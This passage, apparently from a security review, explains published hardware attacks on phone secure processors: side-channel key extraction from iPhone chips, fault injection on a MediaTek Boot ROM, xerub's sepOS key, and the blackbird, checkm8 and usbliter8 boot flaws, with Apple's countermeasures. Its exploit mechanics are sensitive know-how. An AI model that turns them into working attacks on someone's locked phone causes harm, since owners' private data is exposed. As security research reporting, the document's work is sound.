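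An attacker could take the measurements before the owner has the phone. Lisovets and colleagues suggest that a dishonest shop could extract keys from the phones it sells and pass the keys on. The changes made to a phone for the electromagnetic measurements are reversible, so the buyer might notice nothing.

The researchers also extracted the group key. They cite a 2015 article in The Intercept, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which reported that the CIA had attacked this key in the same way in 2011 to study Apple's boot software.

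The leak comes from the AES hardware, so no update can repair it. Lisovets and colleagues expected the attack to work with minor changes on the iPhone 4s, 5 and 5c, but did not test this. Their attack on the iPhone 4 did not require opening the chip. Green had thought that extracting a 5c's key would take something like an electron microscope. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021), a review published shortly before the iPhone 4 results, found no public evidence that physically extracting such a key from the silicon was economically feasible.

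### Electromagnetic faults in a MediaTek chip

Physical fault attacks also work on recent phone processors. *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025), from Ledger's Donjon security laboratory, describes an attack on the MediaTek Dimensity 7300, a chip used in many Android phones. The chip is made on a 4-nanometre process, compared with 45 nanometres for the iPhone 4's processor.

The laboratory used a coil that produces a short electromagnetic pulse, which can make a processor skip an instruction. The coil's driver and the board that controlled the timing were open-source designs that Ledger had published. The researchers had to open the phone but did not have to modify its circuit board.

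Researchers attacked the Boot ROM's repair mode, which is used when a phone cannot start normally. In this mode, a connected computer can read or write memory, but the Boot ROM first checks that the address is one of the few allowed. A pulse at the right moment made the processor skip that check. The researchers could then write to protected memory and run their own code at exception level 3 before Android or the trusted OS had started.

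Between 0.1% and 1% of attempts succeeded. The researchers could restart the phone and try again about once a second, so an attack took a few minutes. They developed the attack between February and early May 2025. MediaTek cannot correct the Boot ROM in chips it has already sold.

Ledger reported the problem to MediaTek, which informed the affected phone makers. MediaTek replied that such attacks were "out of scope" for the chip, which it had designed for consumer products, not for finance or specialised security hardware. It said that makers of products with higher requirements, such as cryptocurrency wallets, should add their own protection. But people keep cryptocurrency wallets and banking apps on ordinary phones, which thieves steal. Ledger has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells separate devices for storing cryptocurrency keys.

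The attack gave Ledger control of the processor, but Ledger did not report recovering an owner's files. In March 2026, the laboratory recovered user data through a separate flaw in phones with MediaTek chips. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto* that Ledger's researchers connected a CMF Phone 1 to a laptop by USB and broke the phone's basic protections within 45 seconds. They obtained the PIN, decrypted the storage and extracted the recovery phrases of several cryptocurrency wallets.

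### Apple's defences for the Secure Enclave

Apple describes countermeasures against each of these methods. The Secure Enclave's separate core should stop attacks like Ryan's, in which the attacking program shared a core with Keymaster. The core also runs at a lower clock speed, which leaves signals more time to arrive. Apple says this helps protect it against clock and power attacks.

The Secure Enclave also has circuits that monitor its voltage and clock speed. They work over a wider range than the rest of the Secure Enclave, so they should still function when other parts make errors. If either value leaves the safe range, they stop the Secure Enclave until the chip resets. These monitors matter because the Secure Enclave shares a power manager and a clock generator with the application processor, as Mandt found in *Demystifying The Secure Enclave Processor* (2016). Apple does not say whether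 they would detect a brief electromagnetic pulse like Ledger's.

Starting with the A9 processor in the iPhone 6s, Apple has protected the Secure Enclave's AES hardware against the kind of statistical power analysis that worked on the iPhone 4. Designers usually do this by mixing secret values with random ones or by making the signal harder to distinguish from noise. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (2021) notes that Apple has not published its method. Outsiders can therefore judge it only by attacking it.

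No publicly known physical attack has extracted a device key from a Secure Enclave. Lisovets and colleagues started to try on an iPhone 7. They ran their own code on its Secure Enclave and had the AES hardware encrypt data of their choice, the same access they had needed on the iPhone 4. When they published, they could not predict whether measurements would reveal the key.

In *Side Channel Attacks on Real-World Devices*, Haas detected the data going into and out of an iPhone's encryption hardware but did not extract a key. Haas later recovered AES keys from an iPhone 7 with 5 to 30 million measurements, as described in *Electromagnetic Side Channel Attacks on Apple CoreCrypto*. Apple's encryption software was using those keys on the application processor, not in the Secure Enclave.

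Power readings available to software on some Macs also reveal information. *Uncovering Software-Based Power Side-Channel Attacks on Apple M1/M2 Systems* (2023) reports recovering six bytes of an AES key on an M2 MacBook Air and two on an M1 Mac mini. This attack also targeted the main processor.

The lack of a public success is limited evidence that the Secure Enclave's protection works, because few researchers have had a way to run code on it, which they need to do to make hundreds of millions of measurements. The oldest models may be the easiest targets, because Apple does not list power-analysis protection for processors before the A9. On iPhones with a secure storage chip, an attacker with the device key would also need the random data in that chip to guess passcodes on other computers.

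## The Secure Enclave firmware key published in 2017

Apple encrypts sepOS, the Secure Enclave's operating system, so for years hardly anyone outside the company could read its code. In August 2017, a hacker known as xerub published the key that decrypts sepOS for the iPhone 5s, the first phone with a Secure Enclave. The key let people read the code, but it did not let them modify the code or decrypt an owner's data. Some news reports nevertheless treated the release as a break-in that exposed people's fingerprints.

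People disagreed about whether readable code makes a phone less safe. Apple still encrypts sepOS on the devices it sells, but in 2024 it began publishing a readable version for the servers that run some of its AI features.

### The 2016 reverse engineering

Before the key came out, the most detailed public account of the Secure Enclave was a 2016 talk by Mandt, Solnik and Wang at the Black Hat security conference. They wrote in their summary that a lack of public scrutiny had led to false claims about the processor.

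A hardware filter keeps the application processor out of the Secure Enclave's memory, so iOS sends requests through a mailbox. The iOS kernel writes an eight-byte message to the inbox, which interrupts the Secure Enclave. The first byte gives the number of the endpoint, the program that should receive the message. The next three bytes hold a tag, the request type and an optional setting, and the last four hold data. The Secure Enclave puts its reply in an outbox and interrupts the application processor. Larger requests go through buffers in memory that both processors can access, because sending a lot of data eight bytes at a time would be slow.

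The sepOS kernel did very little and had about 20 system calls, far fewer than Qualcomm's trusted OS. Drivers and the apps that managed keys, credentials and fingerprints ran outside the kernel as ordinary programs. Only the first program to start could create other programs or manage memory directly, and the rest had to ask it. Apple let very few programs open physical memory: the one that ran the drivers, the one that guarded against the replay of old data, and a debugging tool found only in development versions. On the Huawei phone that Busch and colleagues attacked, even Keymaster could open physical memory.

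To break into sepOS, an attacker first had to control the iOS kernel. They could then send messages to any endpoint (iOS 9 had at most eight) and put data of their choice in the shared buffers. Mandt and colleagues thought that some of the apps behind these endpoints, such as the one for fingerprints, still had a large attack surface.

They also checked which of the usual defences sepOS had against memory errors:

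| Defence | sepOS in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Stack cookies to detect buffer overflows | Present, but the value was always the same |
| Random memory addresses | Absent for both the apps and the kernel |
| Empty gaps next to stacks, to catch overflows | Present, except for each app's main stack |
| Protection for the records that track free memory | Absent |
| Ban on running data as code | Present |

An attacker who found a buffer overflow in a sepOS app would have known the app's address in advance and could have overwritten the cookie with its correct value. Beniamini had to guess the address for Widevine. In these respects, Apple's software was weaker than Qualcomm's, although it had a much smaller kernel and gave its apps fewer powers.

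Mandt and colleagues considered the hardware "light years ahead of competitors" but found a gap in the memory encryption. It hid the Secure Enclave's data but did not detect changes to it, so someone able to tamper with the memory chips could corrupt any 16-byte block. They also warned that the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM had few defences and that one exploitable flaw there would be enough to defeat it. Researchers later found a flaw in the boot code.

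The talk included reconstructed sepOS code, so the three researchers had evidently read the firmware a year before xerub's release. They did not explain in their slides how they had obtained it. Sources told the news site Motherboard that the researchers had acquired prototype iPhones made for use inside Apple, which can be used to extract sepOS. According to Sophos, Solnik replied that the story was based on rumour.

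### What the key was

xerub posted the key on Twitter on 16 August 2017, with links to one tool for decrypting the firmware and another for processing the result. News sites picked it up the next day. Apple did not confirm that the key was real, but researchers at the mobile security company NowSecure tested it and found that it worked, as its founder, Hoog, reported in *New Mobile Risk*.

This firmware key was not the group key. amarioguy (2025), in *An analysis of iBoot’s Image4 parser*, describes how the two are related in the file format that Apple has used since the iPhone 5s. Suppose *G* is the group key and *K* is the key for one firmware file. The file contains two encrypted items:

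Encrypt*ₖ*(sepOS) and Encrypt*ɢ*(*K*)

When the phone starts, the Secure Enclave's encryption hardware uses *G* to recover *K*, which then decrypts the sepOS file. xerub published *K*, so anyone could decrypt that file. But they could not derive *G* from *K*, and *G* would have let them decrypt the sepOS files for every device with the same chip.

David Schuetz, a consultant at the security company NCC Group, found that the published key worked only on firmware for the GSM version of the iPhone 5s running iOS 10.3.3, according to TechTarget's *iPhone Secure Enclave firmware encryption key leaked*. Apple could encrypt the next version with a different key, but anyone who had already downloaded this one could still decrypt it.

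Nobody has publicly established how xerub got the key. xerub would not tell Threatpost (2017) how it was done or whether anyone had warned Apple. Given the file format, someone must have made a Secure Enclave decrypt *K* with its group key, extracted the group key from a chip, or got the key from a person at Apple. Control of iOS or of the application processor's boot software would not have been enough, because the Secure Enclave's group key is separate from the application processor's.

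If xerub did get the firmware key by running code on the Secure Enclave, the flaw that allowed this was more serious than the key itself. Apple's claim that software cannot read the group key could still be true, because code running on the Secure Enclave can use the group key without reading it.

### Reading the code is not the same as changing it

An attacker with the firmware key could decrypt sepOS, remove the limit on passcode attempts and encrypt the altered version with the same key. The signature check would still prevent them from installing it, and the firmware key does not help to get around that check.

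Apple does not sign each firmware file separately. It signs a manifest, a list that includes a digest of every file used at startup. A digest is a short value calculated from a file, and changing even one byte of the file produces a different digest. The Secure Enclave's Boot ROM checks sepOS in several ways:

1. It calculates the digest of the file it has received and compares it with the one in the manifest.
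2. It checks the manifest's signature through a chain of certificates that ends in a root certificate stored in the Boot ROM.
3. It compares the manifest with values in the chip's fuses, including the chip's model and individual number.

An altered sepOS fails the first check. The attacker could replace the digest in the manifest, but then the signature would no longer match. These checks do not depend on encryption. As amarioguy explains, encryption is an optional feature of the format, and Apple could distribute sepOS without it and still stop anyone from altering it.

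The manifest also makes rollback harder than on the Android phones that accepted old trusted apps. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, a device being updated sends Apple's server the digests of the files to be installed, its chip's number and a random value. Apple then approves that specific installation on that device. Apple can stop approving old versions, as it did for iOS 18 on phones that can run iOS 26.

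Mandt and colleagues found that a manifest signed by Apple can also lower a chip's security status, a function they called "rather dangerous". An attacker would need either Apple's signature on such a manifest or a flaw in the code that checks it, and the firmware key provided neither.

### Why the key did not open fingerprint data

IBTimes UK wrongly reported that the key allowed outsiders to decrypt and access Touch ID fingerprint data. The same article quoted xerub as saying that decrypting the firmware "does not equate to decrypting user data".

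The sensor sends encrypted fingerprint readings through the application processor, which cannot decrypt them. The sensor and the Secure Enclave use a shared secret to agree on a new key for each session. Help Net Security's *Decryption key for Apple iOS Secure Enclave Processor firmware revealed* (2017) quotes Apple's security guide, which says that the Secure Enclave encrypts the data it saves to the phone's storage with a key that depends on the device key. The device key is different in every phone, so no single published key could decrypt every iPhone 5s owner's fingerprints.

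Decrypting the owner's files also requires the device key and, for most files, the passcode, neither of which is in the firmware. The published key made sepOS readable, which helped only with finding a flaw in its code. Someone with a stolen iPhone 5s would still have had to find one, take over iOS to reach it, exploit it and then guess the passcode.

Restarting the phone changes the temporary key that encrypts the Secure Enclave's memory, but not the device key, which is fused into the chip. MacRumors (2017) also wrongly stated that the device key changes at each restart.

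### The argument over secrecy

Apple told Threatpost that user data would not be at risk even if the key was real. An unnamed person at the company told TechRepublic that the Secure Enclave had many layers of security and that access to the firmware "in no way provides access" to protected data. Apple planned no fix, which was reasonable because publishing the key had not created a flaw that an update could repair.

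xerub accepted that secrecy helps security but thought that Apple should not rely on it. Apple had stopped encrypting the iOS kernel with iOS 10, and xerub asked whether the company was "not confident enough" to do the same with sepOS. The hope was that public scrutiny would make it more secure in the long run. Patrick Wardle, a researcher at the security company Synack, agreed that a system is less secure if outsiders cannot audit it. Schuetz expected little practical effect unless someone found a very significant flaw, and even that might affect only older devices. Hoog was more cautious, since attackers could study the code as well as researchers and would not report what they found.

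There is good evidence that firmware encryption slows attackers down. *Secure Key Extraction by Physical De-Processing of Apple's A4 Processor*, a classified summary of a presentation about the iPhone 4's chip, describes how encryption hindered US intelligence agencies. They could read Apple's boot code only by first exploiting a flaw in it. Apple quickly repaired such flaws, and the agencies depended on "a very small number of security flaws", many of them already public. The presenters proposed physically extracting the group key from the chip to read the boot code of every A4 device and look for new flaws. They would not have considered such laborious work if encryption had been only a minor obstacle.

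The Secure Enclave's code was not widely available for almost four years after the iPhone 5s went on sale. Apple could use this time to find and fix mistakes before most attackers saw them, but outsiders could not tell whether it did. When Mandt and colleagues examined sepOS in 2016, three years into that period, it still lacked defences that had long been normal in other operating systems.

Secrecy also protects least against the most capable attackers. An intelligence agency can pay for laboratory work, and a well-connected researcher may find a prototype, but a university group that wants to check Apple's claims can usually do neither. The resulting loss of independent review affects everyone. Cerdeira and colleagues showed how much such review can find when they searched OP-TEE's public code.

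Mandt and colleagues could not see the part of the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM that reads the signed file, so they worked out how it probably behaved from code that Apple used elsewhere. A program in iOS did the same job and still had many of its function names. Its code was very similar to code in Apple's other boot software, and part of it came from a library that Apple had published.

Xerub's release probably did more good than harm. The code was for one version of iOS on a four-year-old phone, and the people best able to exploit it had other ways of getting it. Encrypting new firmware still gives Apple a useful delay before others can read it, provided the system would remain secure if everyone could.

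### No flaw traced to the release

No publicly reported flaw in the Secure Enclave is known to have come from reading the sepOS code that xerub's key decrypted, which suggests that the release did not make phones much less safe. There is also no public example of the benefit xerub hoped for, in which a researcher would find a mistake in the decrypted code and report it, and Apple would fix it. The boot-code flaw that researchers found later was in the Boot ROM, which is built into the chip and was not part of the file that the key decrypted.

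This is weak evidence that sepOS had few flaws. Researchers do not always explain how they found a flaw, and someone who intended to use or sell one would have kept quiet. xerub refused to tell Threatpost whether the code had revealed any vulnerabilities. A researcher who cannot run and observe sepOS also has trouble confirming that a flaw found by reading the code is real.

### Readable sepOS on Apple's AI servers

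Apple kept encrypting sepOS on the devices it sells. The sepOS file that amarioguy examined from an M4 Mac mini contained an encrypted firmware key. The iBoot file from the same computer began with a readable label for its compression method, which suggests that Apple had left the file unencrypted.

Apple took a different approach for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Its servers use Apple's own chips, including the Secure Enclave. In June 2024, Apple promised in *Private Cloud Compute* to publish the software for every version of the service within 90 days of recording that version in a public log. Each release would include sepOS and iBoot in readable form, "a first for any Apple platform". A phone sends its data only to servers that can prove they are running software recorded in that log.

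Apple had a reason to be open here that it did not have with phones. It was asking people to send private data to computers in its own buildings and to believe that its staff could not read the data. If outsiders could not inspect the code, they would have to trust that claim without checking it.

In October 2024, Apple released tools that run the Private Cloud Compute server software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac. The tools include a virtual Secure Enclave. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says this makes security research on the component possible for the first time. Researchers can change the software and watch what happens, which xerub's key alone did not allow. The virtual version cannot reveal weaknesses in the physical chip, such as a leak through its power consumption. Apple also had to adapt the startup process and the kernel to make it work. Apple published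 source code for a few parts of the service but released sepOS only in compiled form.

The readable sepOS is for servers, not iPhones. The server and iPhone versions probably share a good deal of code, so a flaw in one might also exist in the other, but a researcher would have to confirm this on a phone whose sepOS is still encrypted.

Apple now pays for such findings. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with full permissions on a Private Cloud Compute server, and up to $100,000 for running code that the server has not reported to users' devices. New terms for its other products took effect in November 2025 (Apple, 2025). The highest standard reward is $2 million, for taking over the kernel through a network without any action by the user, and bonuses can raise the total above $5 million.

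Apple offers up to $500,000 for access to sensitive user data on a device in the attacker's possession. A successful attack on the Secure Enclave of a locked iPhone would presumably fall into this category. The amount depends on what the researcher can demonstrate, so a firmware key like xerub's would not qualify for this reward. However, Apple says it will consider any flaw that affects users' security, even one outside the listed categories.

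## The blackbird flaw in the Secure Enclave's boot code

In July 2020, the Pangu team, a Chinese group with a long record of breaking into iPhones, presented a flaw in the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM at MOSEC, a mobile security conference. The flaw lets an attacker run their own code on the Secure Enclave, which xerub's firmware key did not allow. Apple cannot repair the flaw in devices it has already sold, because the Boot ROM is part of the chip.

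The blackbird flaw is an arithmetic mistake in the Secure Enclave's boot code. Before the Secure Enclave loads sepOS into main memory, it checks that the application processor cannot access that memory. Because of the mistake, it can approve a setting that leaves the memory open. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needs physical access to the device and must already control how its application processor starts.

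Within weeks of the talk, Luca Todesco, one of the developers of the jailbreaking tool checkra1n, posted photos of the attack working on an iOS device and a Mac, according to iDownloadBlog's *Luca Todesco teases SEPROM code execution with checkra1n*. (Jailbreaking means removing Apple's restrictions on what software a device can run.)

### How the Secure Enclave gets its memory

The Secure Enclave that Mandt and colleagues studied in 2016 appeared to have only 4,096 bytes of working memory of its own. sepOS needs far more, so it runs in a reserved region of the phone's main memory, which the researchers call TZ0. A memory controller blocks the application processor from accessing TZ0, but the application processor's own boot software sets TZ0's location.

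The two processors start in this order:

1. The application processor's Boot ROM switches on the Secure Enclave, whose own Boot ROM starts and waits for messages.
2. The application processor's boot software writes the limits of TZ0 into registers, small hardware stores that both processors can read. It then locks the registers.
3. It sends the Secure Enclave a message to continue.
4. The Secure Enclave's Boot ROM checks that the registers are locked and that the addresses in them are correct. If the check fails, it goes no further.
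5. It creates a random key and turns on encryption for TZ0.
6. The application processor provides sepOS. The Boot ROM copies it into TZ0, checks its signature and starts it.

Macs with Apple's own processors use a similar exchange. The *Secure Enclave Processor (SEP)* documentation from Asahi Linux, a project that adapts Linux to these Macs, lists one message about the protected region and another that starts sepOS.

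The fourth step matters most for security. If the application processor could reserve the wrong region without the Secure Enclave detecting this, it could write to the memory where sepOS runs.

### The missing bits

*Prove that I had blackbird* (littlelailo, 2020), a note by a researcher who had found the same flaw, gives the clearest account of the mistake. The registers hold 32 bits each, but the chip's memory addresses can be longer, so Apple removed the last 12 bits of each address before storing it. This loses no information if the region starts and ends at multiples of 4,096 bytes, because those 12 bits are then always zero.

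To use a stored address, the hardware or software has to put the 12 zeros back, which makes the number longer. The memory controller appears to do this with 64-bit numbers, so the whole address fits. The Secure Enclave had a 32-bit processor, and its Boot ROM did the calculation in 32 bits, so any higher bits of the result were lost.

A simplified example shows the effect. Its numbers are hexadecimal, marked by the prefix 0x. Each digit stands for four bits, so restoring 12 bits adds three zeros at the end, and a 32-bit number has room for eight digits.

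| | Correct setting | Attacker's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the register | 0x001000 | 0x101000 |
| Address the memory controller protects | 0x001000000 | 0x101000000 |
| Address the Secure Enclave calculates | 0x01000000 | 0x01000000 |

In the second column, the full address has nine digits, and the Secure Enclave drops the first. The remaining eight match the expected address, so the check succeeds. But the memory controller is protecting a region exactly 4 gigabytes higher, which leaves the region where the Secure Enclave will put sepOS open to the application processor.

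The Boot ROM ignores the top 12 bits of the register. Those bits can hold 4,096 values, so for each correct setting, 4,095 wrong ones also pass the check. littlelailo points out that Apple could have compared the register directly with the expected value, without restoring the 12 bits first. The flaw is named after the Blackbird, a jet built to fly too high to be seen, like the top bits that the Secure Enclave ignores.

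The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit* describes the same mismatch between the Secure Enclave and the memory controller, but says the Boot ROM shifts the bits to the right. That cannot be correct, because a right shift would discard the lowest bits and keep the highest ones.

Rosenberg had found a similar mistake in one of QSEE's memory checks six years earlier. In both cases, the programmers wrote the necessary check but did not allow for numbers that were too large.

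### Why encryption did not protect the older chips

Access to TZ0 is not enough to take over the Secure Enclave, because the memory is encrypted with a key that the application processor never receives. If an attacker wrote a program into TZ0, the Secure Enclave would decrypt it into nonsense.

Apple says that chips from the A8 onwards also detect such changes. When the Secure Enclave writes a block of memory, the hardware calculates an authentication tag from the data and the secret key, and stores the tag with the block. If the Secure Enclave reads a block whose tag is wrong, it stops accepting requests until the device restarts. Mandt and colleagues had reported that the encryption had no such check. They may have been describing the A7 in the iPhone 5s, which Apple's table of features leaves out.

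A tag shows that the Secure Enclave wrote a block but not when. Suppose the Secure Enclave changes a block's contents from 0 to 1. An attacker who copied the encrypted block and its tag before the change can put both back without knowing the key. The tag is still valid, so the Secure Enclave accepts the block and reads 0 again. This is called a replay attack.

Replay also undermines the signature check on sepOS. With blackbird, the application processor can still write to TZ0 after the check, so it can replace parts of the approved contents with blocks that the Secure Enclave encrypted earlier, as long as the key has not changed.

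According to The iPhone Wiki, an attacker can make the Secure Enclave on the A8 and A9 use the same memory encryption key every time it starts. Mandt's slides suggest why. The Boot ROM generated 192 random bits, stored them in TZ0 before encryption was on, and had the AES hardware turn them into the key. Someone who could write to TZ0 at that moment could replace the random bits with fixed ones, so the key would no longer change. They would not learn the key, which went directly from the AES hardware to the memory encryption, but blocks recorded during one attack would work again after a restart.

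The A10 and T2 keep the random bits where the attacker cannot change them, so the key is different at every start. (The T2 is a security chip in some Intel-based Macs, and its Secure Enclave is the same as the A10's.) The attack is still possible on these chips, but it takes more work because recorded blocks are useful only until the device restarts, and the attacker needs a validly signed copy of sepOS each time.

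### Control of the application processor came first

Blackbird works only while the Secure Enclave is running its Boot ROM. An attacker who takes over the iOS kernel through a malicious web page, as the users of Coruna did, cannot use it, because by then the phone has set up TZ0 and started sepOS. An attacker must instead control the application processor's boot software, through a flaw in iBoot or in the Boot ROM that loads it.

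Apple can repair iBoot with an update, but it can't repair the Boot ROM on chips already made. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a flaw in the application processor's Boot ROM on chips from the A5 to the A11. The Boot ROM kept using a piece of memory after releasing it, which let an attacker run code over USB. All the chips that blackbird is known to affect also have this flaw.

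To use checkm8, the attacker connects the phone to a computer and puts it into Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode, an emergency mode for reinstalling its software. The effects disappear when the phone restarts. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, advised that checkm8 did not give an attacker access to data protected by the Secure Enclave without the owner's PIN or fingerprint.

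Blackbird weakened passcode protection on the A8, A9 and A10. An attacker's code running on the Secure Enclave can use the device key and doesn't have to follow sepOS's rules on passcode attempts. The attacker still has to guess the passcode on the phone itself, so a long passcode remains good protection, but a six-digit one is not unless something else limits the guesses.

### The iOS 14 check and how checkra1n removed it

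Apple could not change either Boot ROM, but it could change sepOS. In iOS 14, it added a check for devices with an A10 or later chip. If the device had started from DFU mode and the Secure Enclave then received a request to decrypt user data, the check crashed the device.

Owners normally use DFU mode to reinstall a phone's software, not to read its files. Attackers using checkm8 have to go through DFU mode, so Apple could block most uses of the flaw with little inconvenience to ordinary owners.

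The check also affected people who wanted to jailbreak their own phones. Because checkra1n used checkm8, it started the phone from DFU mode. On a phone with the new check, even an owner who knew the passcode could not open their files afterwards. checkra1n's developers first released iOS 14 support only for the A9 and older chips. They said checkm8 gave them no control over the Secure Enclave, so they could not easily get around the check.

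Blackbird provided that control. The developers announced that they could use it to disable the check on the A10 and the A10X, a related chip for iPads, and that they expected to support devices with those chips within weeks. The iPhone Wiki later listed checkra1n as the only public tool that used blackbird, and said it did so only on the A10 and T2.

Apple's security guide describes hardware that may be behind the iOS 14 check. Since the A10, the Secure Enclave's AES hardware has had "lockable seed bits", settings that change the keys it derives from the device key. Apple uses them to deny access to passcode-protected data when a device starts from DFU mode. If the check relies on these settings, deleting it from sepOS would not be enough, because the hardware would still produce the wrong keys. An attacker would have to take control before the settings are locked, which code that runs as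 early as blackbird's might be able to do.

checkra1n's developers listed the T2 among the devices without the new check. But ironPeak, a security company, wrote that the T2 normally stops with a fatal error if it receives a decryption request in DFU mode, and that blackbird can bypass this. The T2 may have had an earlier check of its own.

### Replay protection and the uncertain status of the A11

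The A11, the chip in the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, has the checkm8 flaw, but there is no public blackbird attack on it. In 2020, checkra1n's developers did not know whether blackbird would help them on the A11, and The iPhone Wiki does not list the chip as affected. littlelailo had examined the Boot ROM only up to the A10. The A11 may therefore contain the same arithmetic mistake without being vulnerable to the same attack.

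The main reason to expect the attack to fail is that Apple added replay protection to the Secure Enclave's memory with the A11. Each block now has an anti-replay value, a number that changes whenever the Secure Enclave writes the block. The hardware includes this number when it calculates the authentication tag, so an old block and its old tag do not match the current number.

An attacker with access to main memory could try to restore the old number as well. To prevent this, the hardware uses an integrity tree. It calculates check values over groups of anti-replay values, then further check values over those, until a single value at the top depends on all of them. The top value is stored in memory inside the Secure Enclave, which the application processor cannot reach even if TZ0 is open. When the Secure Enclave reads a block, the hardware checks every level up to the top. A replayed block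 causes a mismatch, and the Secure Enclave stops until the next restart.

If this protection works as Apple describes, an attacker who made the A11 misplace TZ0 could corrupt the Secure Enclave's memory and make it stop, but could not make it accept old data. An attack might still be possible in the short time before the Boot ROM turns on the protection, which is when attackers seem to have been able to fix the key on the A8 and A9.

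### Keys that depend on sepOS

Apple has also tried to limit the damage if someone gets altered code to run. Since the A10, the Secure Enclave has been able to create keys that depend on both the device key and a digest of the sepOS it is running. An altered sepOS would get different keys, which could not decrypt data encrypted under the original ones.

On the A10, A11 and A12, the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM provides the sepOS digest and locks it in a register. An attacker who controlled the Boot ROM could defeat this by supplying the digest of the genuine sepOS and then running other code.

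With the A13, Apple gave this job to a separate component, the Boot Monitor. When the chip starts, the hardware lets the Secure Enclave run only its Boot ROM, and the Secure Enclave cannot change that restriction itself. To start sepOS, the Boot ROM must send the Boot Monitor the memory address and length of sepOS. The Boot Monitor then resets the Secure Enclave's processor, calculates the digest of sepOS, allows it to run and starts it. It does the same whenever the Secure Enclave needs to run more code during startup, and adds each result to a running digest. The chip uses the final digest to create the keys.

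Apple says it designed this process to protect these keys even if the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM has a flaw. An attacker exploiting a flaw like blackbird might still run altered code on an A13, but the digest would reflect the alteration and the keys would be wrong.

The Boot Monitor cannot help against a buffer overflow in the genuine sepOS, because exploiting it would not change the digest of the code that the Secure Enclave loaded. The Boot Monitor also depends on the memory protection, because an attacker who could change sepOS after it was measured would still have the correct digest. No published attack has tested the Boot Monitor, so the evidence that it works is mainly Apple's description.

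The A11 came out in 2017 and the A13 in 2019, both before Pangu's talk, so neither improvement was a reaction to it. Apple may have already known about the arithmetic mistake, or it may have added the protections because it assumed that any Boot ROM could contain a flaw.

### usbliter8 and the newer chips

For almost seven years after checkm8, nobody published a comparable flaw in the application processor's Boot ROM. Then, on 18 June 2026, a Spanish security company released Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026), which describes a flaw in the A12 and A13. These chips are in the iPhone XS, XR and 11, the second-generation iPhone SE and several iPads. Two related Apple Watch chips also have the flaw.

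The flaw starts in the USB controller, which writes incoming data directly to the phone's memory. The controller keeps up to three packets of a certain type in a buffer. When a fourth arrives, it moves its write position back by the length of three full packets to return to the start of the buffer. But it also accepts packets that are too short, and it moves the position forward only by the length it received. After three short packets, it moves back too far and writes the next packet before the start of the buffer, overwriting other data that the Boot ROM uses.

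As with blackbird, one step was supposed to reverse another exactly and did not. Apple's own software then decided whether the hardware mistake was dangerous:

- On the A11, the USB software resets the controller's position after every packet, so the error cannot build up.
- On the A12 and A13, the software does not do this. The Boot ROM also leaves switched off a component that could limit which memory the controller can reach.
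- On the A14 and later chips, the Boot ROM appears to configure that component correctly, and the flaw is not exploitable.

An attacker needs physical access to the phone, which must be in DFU mode. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), a post by a company that makes forensic software, explains that the attacker also needs a small programmable circuit board, because a normal USB controller cannot send the malformed packets the attack uses. Paradigm Shift needed more effort to attack the A13 than the A12 because the A13 uses pointer authentication, which detects some changes to the addresses that tell a program where to continue.

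A successful attacker can run code before iOS starts, skip the signature checks and load an altered system. The attack does not break the Secure Enclave, so it does not reveal the passcode or decrypt the owner's files. However, 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* quotes Paradigm Shift as saying the flaw "opens up wider attack vectors to compromise the Secure Enclave".

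This is plausible because usbliter8 gives control of the application processor while the Secure Enclave is still starting, as checkm8 did for blackbird. Researchers can now choose the memory settings and messages that the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM receives on an A12 or A13, and look for mistakes in how it handles them. But they would face defences that the A10 did not have.

| Chip | Public flaw in the application processor's Boot ROM | Public blackbird attack | Replay protection | Boot Monitor |
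|---|---|---|---|---|
| A8, A9 | checkm8 | Yes, with a fixed memory key | No | No |
| A10, T2 | checkm8 | Yes, with a new memory key at each start | No | No |
| A11 | checkm8 | No | Yes | No |
| A12 | usbliter8 | No | Yes | No |
| A13 | usbliter8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A14 and later | None known | No | Yes | Yes |

The A12 looks like the easier target of the two newly exposed chips because it has no Boot Monitor. The iOS 14 check, which Apple introduced for the A10 and all later chips, may be a further obstacle on both. usbliter8 requires DFU mode, so if the check is still in place, an attacker who starts an A12 phone this way cannot decrypt the owner's files, even with the correct passcode, unless they also defeat the Secure Enclave.

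Elcomsoft published an improved version of the attack for the A12 on 15 July. The original could start altered boot software only in a raw form that did not work with standard iPhone restore tools. Elcomsoft's version can also read and write memory and load unsigned software in Apple's usual format. The company wants to use the flaw to extract data from more phones, but it did not report any attack on the Secure Enclave.

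By early December 2026, no one else had publicly reported a Secure Enclave attack based on usbliter8. This is weak evidence that the A12 and A13 will resist such an attack, because usbliter8 had been public for less than six months, and ten months passed between the publication of checkm8 and Pangu's talk on blackbird. Companies that sell access to locked phones also have good reason to keep such an attack secret.

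Magnet Forensics, which owns the phone-unlocking tool GrayKey, sued Paradigm Shift and a former Magnet engineer over usbliter8 on 7 July, according to Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (2026). Magnet claims that usbliter8 is its own confidential method and that the engineer, who left in November 2024, passed it on. If that is true, Magnet kept the flaw secret for at least 19 months before the public learned of it.

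According to the complaint, as reported in the Ukrainian news article *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone, звинувачує колишнього працівника за крадіжку секретів* (Сизов, 2026), Magnet used the flaw to let its customers break into iPhones. usbliter8 alone would not decrypt the files on a locked phone. Magnet may have combined it with another method, possibly an unpublished flaw in the Secure Enclave, or its customers may have been able to get only data not protected by the passcode.

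On 21 July, a judge ordered Paradigm Shift to take down its article and code while the case continues. The judge noted that the engineer might have recreated the method from memory without copying any files. By then, the article had been online for a month, and Elcomsoft had published its own version six days earlier.

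## Guessing passcodes on locked phones, and the separate chips that count the guesses

Police forces open locked phones with tools from companies such as Cellebrite and Magnet Forensics, which makes GrayKey. The companies keep their methods secret, partly because Apple and Google fix the flaws they learn about. Leaked lists of the phones these tools can open are evidence of unpublished attacks.

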